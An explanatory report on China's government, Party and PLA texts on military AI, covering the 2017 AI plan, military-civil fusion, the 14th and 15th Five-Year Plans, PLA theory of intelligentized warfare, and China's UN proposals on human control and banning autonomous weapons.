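# China's official and military positions on military AI and the idea of an AI arms race

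## Who speaks for China on military AI, and what the 2017 plan says about competition

China's government, its ruling Communist Party and its armed forces have all published texts relevant to the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). The government denies taking part in an arms race, most recently in a November 2025 white paper on arms control. It also plans to reach a world-leading level in AI by 2030 and to build "intelligent" combat forces. Whether these positions conflict depends partly on who issued each text and whom it binds.

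### Who issues which texts

The Party ranks above the state and commands the army, so its texts rank first. These are the decisions of its Central Committee and the statements of Xi Jinping, who is the Party's general secretary, the state president and the chairman of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The five-year plan for 2026–2030 followed this order. In October 2025 the Central Committee adopted a proposal for the plan, and Xi explained the reasoning in an *Explanation of the Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party* (2025). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the proposal "highly authoritative" in its translation, *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party*. The State Council, China's cabinet, then sent a draft outline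 to the legislature, the National People's Congress, which adopted it in March 2026. According to CSET, an "outline" is the longest and most authoritative version of a five-year plan.

State Council plans come next. They direct ministries and provinces, often with targets and dates. The five-year plan ranks highest among them. Under the 14th, for 2021–2025, plans for a single field support the national plan and must fit its aims, according to CSET's translation. MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes the modern five-year plan as a strategic guide for party, government and people, very different from the old Soviet lists of production targets. A plan for one technology ranks below the five-year plan, and ministry plans rank lower still. The State Council also issues white papers through its Information Office, but these explain and defend policy, largely to foreign readers,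 and do not assign work to officials.

The Foreign Ministry speaks for China at the United Nations and issues position papers there. These papers state the official position to other governments, but they are not treaties, and the ministry does not command the PLA. Ministry of National Defence spokespeople also speak officially, but their ministry handles military diplomacy and the press, while the Central Military Commission gives the troops their orders. A spokesperson's answer is therefore good evidence of what the leadership wants foreigners to hear, but weaker evidence of what units are preparing to do.

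PLA institutions have published several editions of textbooks such as *The Science of Military Strategy*, which teach officers how to think about war. These textbooks reflect institutional views, but the regulations that govern operations remain secret. *PLA Daily* is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission. Its editorials give the leadership's position, while its signed articles give the views of officers or researchers whom the editors chose to publish. Academics and retired officials do not speak for the state, even if they once held high office.

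This order follows the chain of command, though for the lower sources it is a rule of thumb. It ranks the sources by authority, not usefulness. The highest texts tend to be the vaguest about AI, and officers who cannot commit the state to anything write most openly about how China might fight.

The main documents, by date:

- July 2017: the State Council issues the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan).
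- March 2021: the National People's Congress passes the 14th Five-Year Plan.
- December 2021: China submits a position paper on military AI to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the main UN forum for talks on autonomous weapons.
- October 2023: Xi announces the Global AI Governance Initiative.
- November 2025: the State Council Information Office publishes *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*.
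- March 2026: the National People's Congress adopts the 15th Five-Year Plan.

### Competition in the 2017 plan

The 2017 plan is the fullest official statement of why China wants to lead in AI. DigiChina, a project on Chinese digital policy at the think tank New America, published an English version, *Full Translation* (2017). The State Council's Chinese original, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), clarifies several points that are unclear in the English.

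In the opening section of the 2017 plan, the State Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition". It says the major developed countries already treat AI as a way to raise their competitiveness and protect their security, and are issuing plans for core technology, talent and standards. It adds that China's own security situation has become more complex, and concludes that China must plan at the national level too. It wants China to gain a "first-mover advantage" and the "strategic initiative", which means acting early enough to shape how the field develops instead of reacting to others.

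The translation uses "initiative" for two different Chinese terms. The State Council says developed countries seek *zhudaoquan* (主导权), the power to lead or dominate, while China seeks *zhanlüe zhudong* (战略主动), the strategic initiative. The plan attributes the more aggressive-sounding aim to other countries, though a foreign government watching China's progress might struggle to tell the two aims apart.

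The State Council wrote about first-mover advantage in AI while believing that China was behind. It lists some strengths, including second place in the world for AI papers and patents and a lead in speech and image recognition. But it also says that China lacks major original results, trails developed countries by a wide margin in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips, and has far fewer top researchers than it needs. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), two analysts of Chinese technology policy, reached a similar conclusion seven months later in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* and dismissed press reports that China had already overtaken the United States.

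It set out to close the gap in three steps:

| Year | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion RMB | Over 1 trillion RMB |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Over 400 billion RMB | Over 5 trillion RMB |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications at a world-leading level overall | Over 1 trillion RMB | Over 10 trillion RMB |

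The 2017 plan's monetary targets are all for industry size, and they imply that the core AI industry would grow by about 21 per cent a year for a decade. The State Council set no target for weapons, military units or defence spending.

The best-known phrase in the plan is that China should become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. This could also mean "a major centre", because Chinese has no articles and the same translators render *zhuyao* (主要), the word for "primary" here, as "major" when the State Council refers to the "major developed countries". But the 2030 goal also includes reaching a world-leading level in theory, technology and applications, so the ambition to lead does not depend on that phrase alone.

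In the 2017 plan, strategic competition is a contest among states over a technology they expect to decide their future wealth and security. They compete through research, talent, standards, companies and markets. An arms race is narrower, with rivals quickly expanding or improving their forces in response to one another. The State Council does present China's effort partly as a response to what other countries are doing, but it doesn't count forces or name a rival. Some of the plan's measures would be odd in a pure race. For instance, the State Council encourages foreign AI companies to open research centres in China and wants to draft international standards jointly with others.

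That distinction holds only as long as the results of the civilian contest stay civilian, and the State Council did not intend them to.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is the Chinese policy of moving technology, people and standards in both directions between civilian and defence organizations. DigiChina translates the term as "military-civilian integration". The 2017 plan lists it as one of six "focus tasks" and covers it in one five-sentence paragraph, less than 2 per cent of the Chinese text.

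In this paragraph, the State Council wants research on basic AI theory and key general-purpose technologies to be guided by military and civilian sharing, a clause missing from the English version. Research institutes, universities, companies and defence manufacturers are to set up regular channels of communication. AI should strongly support command decisions, military simulation and defence equipment, while defence laboratories should pass their results to civilian industry. (The English version translates 军事推演, which means simulation or wargaming, as "military deduction".) Capable civilian researchers are to join major defence projects, and all kinds of AI technology should enter defence innovation quickly. The State Council also calls for common technical standards and shared research platforms and bases.

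The plan also discusses defence outside this paragraph, so a word count understates its place. The State Council lists "national defense construction" among the fields of wide AI use by 2025, beside manufacturing, medicine, cities and agriculture, and lists it again for 2030. It also wants civilian AI platforms open to joint military use. The statement of guiding ideology makes the deep integration of AI with "the economy, society and national defense" the main line of the effort.

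Local governments had to turn this into projects. Tianjin, a port city with the rank of a province, issued a 2018–2020 action plan for military-civil fusion in "intelligent technologies", and listed the 2017 plan among the documents it was meant to fulfil. According to CSET's summary, the city promised to deepen cooperation with the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences on advanced AI, operating systems and drones, and to build a platform where local companies could bid for PLA research and production contracts. Tianjin's plan mixed civilian and military purposes even under a single heading, brain-computer interfaces, where it proposed both brain-controlled wheelchairs for disabled people and brain-controlled automatic sniper rifles. It also included robots that strip rust from ships' hulls. Several items aimed at self-sufficiency, including precision polishing machines that foreign export controls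 kept out of China.

The Tianjin plan is good evidence of intent but not of results. CSET notes that it is among the most detailed of many local fusion plans, so it is not typical. CSET adds that the city did not explain how it would fund its objectives beyond seeking central subsidies, drawing on an industry fund and encouraging banks to help. According to CSET, Chinese advocates of fusion cite the United States as their model, because private companies there sell advanced technology to the armed forces and turn military inventions into commercial products.

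One way to read the 2017 plan as a whole is as an industrial policy with a defence part. The targets, most of the text and the way the government carried out the plan support this reading. Triolo and Goodrich report that the State Council set up an implementation office under the Ministry of Science and Technology, with 15 other agencies taking part. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had been investing in AI well before the plan appeared, and Triolo and Goodrich think officials were "riding a wave" that private companies had started.

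On the other reading, the plan is a national strategy with military ends. Supporters of this reading can cite the guiding ideology and details in the same essay. Three PLA organizations took part in the implementation office, and the plan's advisory committee included a PLA academician and a specialist from the National University of Defense Technology. Triolo and Goodrich write that the PLA's main interest was to absorb private-sector innovations quickly. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute later republished the translation in its series *In Their Own Words*, which shows that American military analysts thought the plan worth reading but is only slight evidence of its purpose.

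The first reading fits the document better. Nearly all of the plan concerns economic growth, public services and scientific standing, and a government with a mainly military purpose would have had little need for sections on elder care and smart courts. But the plan's brief treatment of military uses is not evidence of restraint. The State Council, a civilian cabinet, does not command the PLA, and Triolo and Goodrich note that the PLA had its own AI research programmes. The plan would probably have looked much the same whether the PLA's ambitions were small or large. It does show that the government wanted the PLA to have early use of whatever civilian industry produced.

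### What changed in the 15th Five-Year Plan

The 14th and 15th Five-Year Plans rank above the 2017 plan, and comparing their defence chapters shows how the official wording has changed. Different translators produced the English versions, so small differences in phrasing mean little.

Both plans call for the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Intelligentization is the PLA's word for the spread of AI through its forces. The language of competition has also lasted. In October 2025 the Central Committee wrote of the need to "seize the strategic initiative" amid fierce international competition, and the state outline of March 2026 uses nearly the same wording.

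The military goals have broadened from equipment to whole forces and the means of defeating an enemy's. In 2021 the aim was to speed up the development of "intelligentized weapons and equipment". In 2026 the aim is to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces and counter-capabilities", according to *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a translation by EUCLERA, a technical assistance project on Chinese legal reform. The outline also calls for the PLA to make more use of networks and data "to develop an intelligent military system". *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare* (Nishanth P, 2026), published by the defence publisher Janes, concludes that the plan prioritizes the PLA's shift to intelligentized warfare. This is a fair inference from the goals, but "intelligentized warfare" is the PLA theorists' term, and the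 outline's defence chapters discuss forces and systems without setting out a theory of war.

The wording on fusion has become more discreet. The 14th plan listed AI, biotechnology, quantum technology and other fields for joint military and civilian planning. The matching chapter of the 15th does not name AI. It promises instead a better channel for "military adoption of frontier science and technology achievements" from the civilian side, common standards, and mutual reinforcement between new industries and new combat capabilities. The shift in tone began earlier. IGCC (2022), a University of California institute that studies global conflict, had already described the 14th plan as "downplaying" the fusion strategy. Although the label has become less prominent, transferring civilian technology to the PLA remains an explicit task.

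China's civilian AI policy now leaves out defence. The State Council launched its "AI+" campaign in *国务院关于深入实施"人工智能+"行动的意见* (2025) with six priority fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. The 15th Five-Year Plan uses the same six. In 2017, the State Council had covered civilian and military AI in one document and said openly how each should serve the other. The Five-Year Plan's 2026 outline covers them in chapters more than a hundred pages apart, so readers have to connect the two themselves.

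## What PLA writers mean by "intelligentized warfare"

The five-year plans call for intelligent forces but do not describe the war those forces would fight. PLA officers and researchers have tried to describe it, mostly in military journals and on the theory pages of *PLA Daily*. They call it intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), a form of war in which AI helps find targets, choose actions, steer weapons and influence the enemy's mind.

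Few PLA writers define "intelligentized warfare." Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a study for the American research organization CNA, surveyed 52 Chinese articles and found no agreed definition. In one of the few definitions they found, AI serves to "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence" across a military system. PLA writers disagree most about how far AI should replace people.

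### From mechanization to intelligentization

PLA theorists divide modern military history into mechanized, informatized and intelligentized stages. Mechanization replaced muscle with engines, and armies competed over the range, mobility and firepower of their tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatization linked these platforms through networks, and armies competed to collect information and deny it to the enemy. Pollpeter and Kerrigan explain that information systems help people do their jobs in informatized war, while AI takes over some of those jobs in intelligentized war. An informatized force can send a drone's video to headquarters within seconds. An intelligentized force would also have software that spots a missile launcher in the video and proposes a weapon to hit it.

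"Intelligentization" also takes in warehouses, training and repairs, while "intelligentized warfare" usually refers to the fighting itself.

The stages overlap, and each grows out of the one before. Wang Huaimin (2024), in *Intrinsic logic of integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization*, argues that each stage produced the tool that overcame its own limits. The mechanical age produced the computer, and the information age produced AI. The military commentator Zhang Junshe told Guo Yuandan of the *Global Times* in March 2026 that the PLA had basically completed mechanization and made important progress in informatization, but had only just begun intelligentization (*国防支出首提"智能化"*, 2026).

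### What is policy and what is theory

The Party has decided that the PLA will adopt AI throughout its forces. Xi told the Party Congress in October 2017 that the PLA would "accelerate the development of military intelligentization" (quoted in Pollpeter and Kerrigan). At the next congress, in 2022, he called on it to "accelerate the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces", as quoted in the translator's note to Zhang (2024), *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, which was part of a series in the newspaper *People's Navy* explaining intelligentization to sailors. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, mistakenly writes that the 2017 congress did not mention intelligentization, though Takagi's count of three mentions in 2022 does show the term's growing prominence.

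The July 2019 defence white paper states that the first signs of intelligentized war are visible. Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) considered this a notable change, because the PLA has historically based its strategy on its view of how wars are fought. But the government was describing a trend, and it did not order the PLA to prepare for intelligentized war instead of informatized war.

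China's National Defense University went further in its 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*. Mayer (2025) writes in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* that the textbook makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict and marks a "decisive doctrinal turn". "Doctrinal" is probably too strong for a textbook. Pollpeter and Kerrigan, who studied articles published up to December 2020, concluded that the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding of the concept.

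A new military strategic guideline, which sets the kind of war the PLA must be ready to win, would be better evidence of a change in doctrine. Chai and Hsieh, two researchers at a Taiwanese defence institute, wrote in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* (December 2024) that the PLA might in future change its aim from winning informatized wars to winning intelligentized ones.

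In March 2026 a PLA spokesman named intelligentization among the priorities for defence spending for the first time, Guo reports. But PLA writers still argue about how much machines should decide, whether large swarms or small units will dominate and whether AI makes war more likely.

### How AI is supposed to help

Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Of these, 132 mentioned intelligentization or the military use of AI. Takagi counted 40 on military decisions, 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on influencing the enemy's mind and 10 on battlefield awareness.

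The first step is battlefield awareness. Satellites, radars, drones and undersea sensors already produce more data than staff officers can read, and separate systems often handle land, sea, air and space. AI would sort the data and combine it into one picture. PLA writers expect this to speed up the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a term they take from the American air force officer John Boyd. They argue that informatization mainly let forces send information faster, while AI would speed up all four steps.

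Some PLA writers expect AI's part in command to grow in three phases. At first, a commander would ask a language model about similar battles in the past. Later, the model would draft reconnaissance, firing and operational plans from the commander's guidance. In the last phase, AI would run the process from planning through combat and dominate the decisions. Writers cite AlphaZero as evidence that this is possible, because the program mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. The comparison is weak because, unlike war, Go has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board.

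Unmanned weapons would carry out many of these decisions. The most popular idea is the swarm, in which hundreds or thousands of cheap drones share information, divide up targets and exhaust the enemy's expensive defences. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology predict that unmanned systems will first equal crewed ones in number and later become the "main actors" in war. Others expect mixed forces, such as a larger craft that carries and commands smaller drones, because people and machines make up for each other's weaknesses. A few argue instead that AI will let smaller units do the work of large ones.

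The PLA places operations against the enemy's perception and will in what it calls the cognitive domain (认知域). One method is propaganda targeted with the tools of online advertising. AI analyzes what people read and buy, then sends them messages or faked videos likely to frighten or divide them. Another method is to corrupt the data that enemy commanders and their machines rely on. The category is loose enough that one writer's early example is Russia's use of electronic warfare to take over six of 13 drones attacking its air base in Syria, which seems closer to jamming than to psychological operations.

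This literature also varies in quality. Another writer, citing unnamed media reports, claims that American forces used a brain-control weapon to make Iraqi insurgents surrender in 2007. Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that their sources are not research publications and may not reflect what the technology can do.

### One strike from detection to damage assessment

Suppose an enemy air-defence radar switches on during a battle. PLA writers describe the parts of the response in separate articles. Put together, they look roughly like this:

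| Step | What AI would do | What a commander would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Pick the radar's signal out of the jamming and work out its operating mode | Where to search and which targets matter most |
| Identify and track | Combine the signal with data from other sensors and flag possible decoys | Whether the identification is good enough to act on |
| Assign | Compare the available weapons by capability and expected damage, then match one to the target | Whether to attack |
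| Strike | Guide the weapon and coordinate it with others | Whether to change or stop the attack |
| Assess | Estimate the damage and suggest whether to strike again | Whether the mission has succeeded |

The last column reflects the strictest writers, who want people to keep control at every step. One insists that commanders at all levels must personally decide to begin operations and issue the orders. Two others want people to position the forces, choose the targets and define success, and would then leave reconnaissance, strike and damage assessment to the weapons.

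*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) for the American research organization RAND, translates a proposal for assigning weapons to targets. Gao and Chen, who serve in an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, call their method "order-dispatch" (订单派单). Planners would issue a live list of targets instead of deciding in advance which unit strikes which target. Software would match each target with the most suitable weapon, much as a ride-hailing app matches a passenger with a driver. The system would then connect the different forces and "autonomously" complete the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to destroying it. The translated passage does not mention a commander's approval.

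Most of the time savings would come from removing the pauses in which people read reports, consult other services and wait for orders. Some writers hope to cut decisions to milliseconds. No commander can approve anything that fast, so the PLA would have to give up some approvals to get the full benefit. It could still save a good deal of time by automating only the search and the paperwork.

Wang and colleagues considered AI well suited to finding and classifying targets but thought the models of late 2025 too brittle for full tactical autonomy, a judgement that may date quickly. They also found many reports of PLA units using AI in logistics, but only conceptual discussion of faster OODA loops and cooperating swarms. Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026) reports that in August 2026 China unveiled a strike-planning system that helps commanders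 and pilots prioritize targets. At least part of the sequence has therefore moved beyond theory.

### What worries the writers

Many of the same writers doubt that any of this will work as planned, most often because of problems with data. Machine learning usually needs large sets of labelled examples, but data from reconnaissance and intercepted messages is unlabelled, incomplete and mixed with enemy fakes. Methods that succeeded in civilian speech or image recognition may therefore fail in battle. Data on underwater conditions and complex air combat is especially scarce. PLA researchers propose collecting more data in exercises, generating artificial data and designing models that can learn from small samples.

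They also expect AI to fail in ways that officers will miss. Language models invent facts. Recommendation systems can trap a commander in an "information cocoon" by hiding options that do not fit the patterns the systems have learned. Some mistakes would be so unlike human ones that nobody would think to check for them.

An enemy could use false signals, maps and videos to cause further errors. Wang and colleagues quote two authors who think AI may "change the nature of the fog of war" without removing it. Other researchers worry about back doors in software and about attacks on the computing centres and power plants that AI needs.

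Several writers fear losing control of autonomous weapons, which could act against their operators' intentions or kill civilians indiscriminately. One calls total machine autonomy "a disaster for the whole human race". An article in *PLA Daily* on New Year's Eve 2024 argued that AI should improve human decisions but not replace the people who make them, according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). Human-machine teamwork is a theme in 34 of the 52 articles in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample, and only a minority of the writers expect machines to replace people completely.

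This preference for human control is partly political. Marxist and Maoist teaching holds that people decide wars, and the PLA has long claimed that committed soldiers can defeat a better-armed enemy. That claim is much weaker if algorithms win battles. The Party also prefers to keep command and political control at the centre, but a separate RAND analysis (2026) found PLA researchers arguing that lower-level commanders need more freedom to decide quickly.

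The writers also disagree about how speed affects escalation. Some warn that operations could move faster than political leaders can respond and turn a crisis into a war nobody intended, or that cheap robots will make war more tempting by lowering its cost. Others see speed as an advantage, and one calls the ability to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism" of war. A few reject the idea that AI makes war more likely and compare the destructive power of AI weapons to that of nuclear arms.

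### Do PLA writers ignore the largest risks?

Takagi concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware" of AI's dangers, including uncontrolled weapons, accidental first strikes and escalation. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found little attention to escalation, uncontrolled AI, political instability or the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from their different sources. Takagi read a full year of theory articles in a newspaper, where officers discuss the nature of war. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025, many of them from 16 mainly technical journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Acta Automatica Sinica*. Engineers writing about drone flight paths have little reason to discuss a nuclear crisis. The team added news and commentary found through keyword searches, and sometimes could read only an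 abstract.

They also asked different questions. Takagi recorded which dangers the writers raised but, unlike for the uses of AI, gave no count for each, so a danger can appear in his account even if only a few articles mentioned it. Wang and colleagues judged how much attention each danger received. They may also mean something broader by "uncontrolled AI agency" than a malfunctioning drone. Their sources include a warning from researchers at the National University of Defense Technology that autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for military action, so escalation was not entirely absent.

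Both findings can be true, because PLA theorists know about these risks but the engineers developing the systems rarely write about them in public. Wang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether this reflects a lack of interest, a restriction of sensitive topics to classified journals or a decision to leave them to civilian experts. Civilians and soldiers may be writing about the risks elsewhere, since Yuan (2026) reviews Chinese debates about the benefits and risks of bringing AI into nuclear forces.

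### Overtaking a stronger rival

In these texts the United States is both the main threat and the main example. The warning about autonomous weapons refers to "an individual hegemonic country" that would intervene abroad more readily if it had them. When Google relaxed its limits on military AI in February 2025, an official PLA social media account warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box". Yet several articles in CNA's survey present AI as a way for the PLA to catch up with or surpass the American military.

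The hope rests on the idea that a new stage of war makes old advantages less valuable. If cheap swarms can exhaust costly defences, a lead in advanced ships and aircraft matters less. According to Takagi's summary, some writers go further and argue that "first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond". One writer compares today's military problems to the horse manure that covered London's streets in the early twentieth century, which stopped being a problem once cars arrived.

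There are precedents both for doubting new theories of warfare and for taking them seriously. Takagi recalls that theorists in the 1920s wrongly believed bombing alone could win wars. But Germany defeated France in 1940 with fewer and weaker tanks because it had worked out a better way to use them.

Official policy requires the PLA to build mechanized, informatized and intelligentized forces together, so any leap would mean overtaking the rival rather than skipping a stage. Chai and Hsieh agree that AI gives China a "window of opportunity" to narrow the gap, but they expect American technology restrictions to keep it behind in military AI in the short term. One obstacle is computing power, which PLA writers count among the foundations of intelligentized warfare. The introduction to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a translated *PLA Daily* article, cites an Alibaba research leader's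 estimate in January 2026 that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times more computing power than Chinese ones.

### From theory to example in 2026

The American and Israeli war against Iran gave PLA writers a real campaign to cite. A *PLA Daily* commentary called it the first war in which AI was part of the whole cycle of operations, from intelligence analysis and target identification to planning and assessment. Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that the commentary said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point" and urged the PLA to adopt the technology faster. It recommended focusing on early warning, real-time tracking and predicting enemy intent.

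This is better evidence than a board game, and it makes a distant theory harder to dismiss. But it does not resolve the writers' doubts about data and deception, because systems that worked against Iran might fail against an enemy better able to jam or fool them.

China's leaders used more cautious language that summer. At a Politburo study session on 30 July, Xi asked for "decisive progress" in military modernization, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). PTI's *Enhance use of AI to develop ‘intelligent military’* (2026) reports that he also called for greater use of AI to develop an "intelligent military system". Defence Ministry spokesperson Chen Xi repeated the goal in August.

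The Russian broadcaster RT covered Chen's remarks under the headline *China acelerará la integración de la IA en sus Fuerzas Armadas* ("China will speed up the integration of AI into its armed forces", 2026). In the remarks RT quotes, Chen promised to supply advanced combat capabilities faster but to build the intelligent military system "gradually". That is consistent with Zhang Junshe's assessment in March that the PLA had only just begun. Chen was repeating Xi's goal, which was already in the March five-year plan, and it is unclear from the quoted remarks how much a machine may decide.

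## What China proposes abroad: restraint and human control

China's diplomats have consistently said for years, in general terms, that people must stay in control of weapons. They set out this position most fully in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which China submitted to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The paper lists requests to all governments.

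### The 2021 position paper

China grouped its requests under eight headings:

| Heading | What China asks of countries |
|---|---|
| Strategic security | Develop military AI prudently, seek no absolute military advantage, and avoid miscalculation and escalation |
| Military policies | Never use AI to start a war, pursue hegemony or undermine another country's sovereignty and territorial security |
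| Law and ethics | Make sure new weapons comply with the law of war, reduce collateral casualties and prevent misuse |
| Technological security | Keep weapons under human control, try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time, and restrict the military use of AI data |
| Research and development | Show self-restraint, keep people involved throughout a weapon's life, and hold people responsible for what it does |
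| Risk management and control | Regulate military AI by tier and category, avoid premature use of dangerous technology and limit its spread |
| Rules-making | Work towards a universal regime through open, multilateral talks |
| International cooperation | Help developing countries govern AI, and oppose ideological lines and technological barriers |

China addresses its call to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" above all to "major countries", and repeated it in a submission to the UN, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). The word "absolute" still allows a smaller advantage, such as the "first-mover advantage" that the State Council wanted in 2017, and China has not explained how to distinguish the two. The request would most constrain whichever country is ahead, which PLA writers believe is the United States, but it would also constrain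 China if China took the lead.

China says weapon systems "must be under human control", but it calls only for "efforts" to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. A government whose efforts failed could therefore still field the weapon. The 2025 white paper and the 2025 UN submission both repeat the demand for human control, but the submission leaves out suspension. The demand matches some PLA writers' own worries about losing control.

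China objects to using AI for aggression but does not ask countries to give up advanced weapons. It assumes they will keep "developing advanced weapon systems" for legitimate defence. China calls its own defence policy defensive, so by its own account the intelligent combat forces in its five-year plan are legitimate. It also regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, so it would not accept that using force there undermined another country's sovereignty.

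The objection to "overstretching the notion of national security" appears under the last heading, international cooperation. It is obviously aimed at American export controls and company blacklists, which Washington justifies on security grounds.

The paper lacks several things a treaty would need. It proposes no ban on any weapon. It does not define human control, such as whether a person must approve each strike or need only be able to stop one. It sets no measurable limits, such as how long a weapon may search for targets or over how wide an area. Nor does it propose any way to verify compliance, so China and other governments would have to take each other's word. Verification would be hard under any treaty on this subject, because a software update could turn a drone that waits for approval into one that does not, and the two would look identical to an inspector.

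The Takshashila Institution concluded in *Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI* that Beijing wanted to present itself as a responsible international player. This is plausible, since the requests require little of China, but governments often make arms control proposals partly for their image. A better test is whether China has since accepted more specific commitments.

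### Why China links restraint to access

The Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is mostly about civilian AI. In its only sentence on military AI, China asks all countries, especially major ones, to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to it.

China says much more about access to the technology. It wants all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It calls for open-source sharing and more say for developing countries, and supports talks at the UN on an international institution to govern AI. It opposes both "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development and supply-chain barriers created by "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

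Beijing links arms control to cooperation on peaceful technology because AI is dual-use. The same chips and models can serve a hospital or a missile unit, so controls meant to slow military use also slow civilian use. The link also has a strategic logic, since a country that kept the best AI to itself could gain the absolute advantage that China warns against. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reports that at the UN in October 2026, China called for both stronger arms control and more cooperation on peaceful technology.

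The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar bargain. Most of its members gave up nuclear weapons and kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. But they also accepted inspections, and China has suggested nothing comparable for AI.

Critics see the link as a way for China to get chips and models in return for very little restraint. Their best evidence is military-civil fusion, which makes a promise of peaceful use hard to trust. They can also point out that Xi announced the initiative in October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its chip export rules, although officials must have started drafting such a broad text before then.

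The critics have a strong case on military-civil fusion, and China does not answer it in its papers. Its 2021 request to restrict the military use of AI data fits poorly with the policy. But China is addressing developing countries as well as Washington. They form a majority at the UN, and many of them want access to AI for reasons unrelated to the PLA.

### Which weapons China would ban

China once took a broader view of the dangers. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), it doubted that lethal autonomous weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, said they could not make proportionate decisions and warned that they would make wars easier to start. It supported a binding protocol on the use of such weapons. It also dismissed "meaningful human control", a phrase that many campaigners favour, as too vague.

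By 2022 its emphasis had changed. In its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), China argued that general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defence, and that military AI should help to reduce casualties and protect civilians. It proposed dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which countries would ban, and acceptable ones, which they would regulate. An unacceptable weapon has these characteristics:

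1. Lethality: it carries enough explosive, or has other sufficient means, to kill.
2. Autonomy: people do not intervene in or control any part of its task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

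China's proposed ban would apply to weapons with all five characteristics. China adds that the list is "not limited to" these, but if a weapon had to meet every criterion, a longer list would make the ban narrower.

Under China's proposal, an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as it is always under human control. China says this means people can use the weapon in a secure, credible, reliable and manageable way, suspend it at any time, and keep to the law of war. This is the closest China has come to defining human control.

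Three cases show where the lines fall:

| Criterion | Loitering munition that an operator can call off | Swarm that has lost its radio link | System that proposes targets for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
| Autonomy for the whole task | No | No, if people controlled it before the link failed | No |
| Impossible to stop | No | Yes, unless its software makes it stop | No |
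| Indiscriminate | No, if it attacks only set targets | No, if it attacks only set targets | No, if the person checks properly |
| Evolution | No, if its software is fixed | No, if its software is fixed | No, if its software is fixed |
| **Inside the ban?** | **No** | **No** | **No** |

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. It can be acceptable under China's criteria even if software chose the target, because the operator can call it off. The protection this offers depends on whether the operator has time to notice a mistake, and China does not specify a minimum time.

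Drone swarms are the hardest case. If jamming cuts off 40 armed drones from their operators and they keep attacking the type of vehicle they were programmed to find, nobody can suspend them, so they fail China's test for an acceptable weapon. But they don't meet all five criteria for a ban either, and China does not say what should happen to weapons in between. Engineers could make the drones turn back whenever they lose contact, but an enemy could then defeat the whole swarm with a jammer, and PLA writers hope to use swarms against the kind of enemy that would try this.

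A system that proposes targets may fall outside the talks, because China wants them to focus on platforms that carry a lethal payload. The strike-planning system that China unveiled in August 2026 appears to be of this type. A person who approves every target is formally in control, whether they spend ten minutes on each one or approve a hundred in an hour. China complained about vague phrases in 2016, but its own wording is vague on this point.

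Critics say that the ban would cover almost no real weapons. No commander wants a weapon that strikes regardless of target, cannot be recalled and changes in ways its makers did not expect, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China could sign such a ban without cancelling any weapon it is likely to build.

The best defense of China's narrow ban is that the proposal also sets a much stricter rule for acceptable weapons. The CCW's Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons is a precedent for outlawing a narrow class of weapon early, and a narrow ban is easier to pass in a forum that works by consensus. China has also invited more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, so its definition of a banned weapon could improve.

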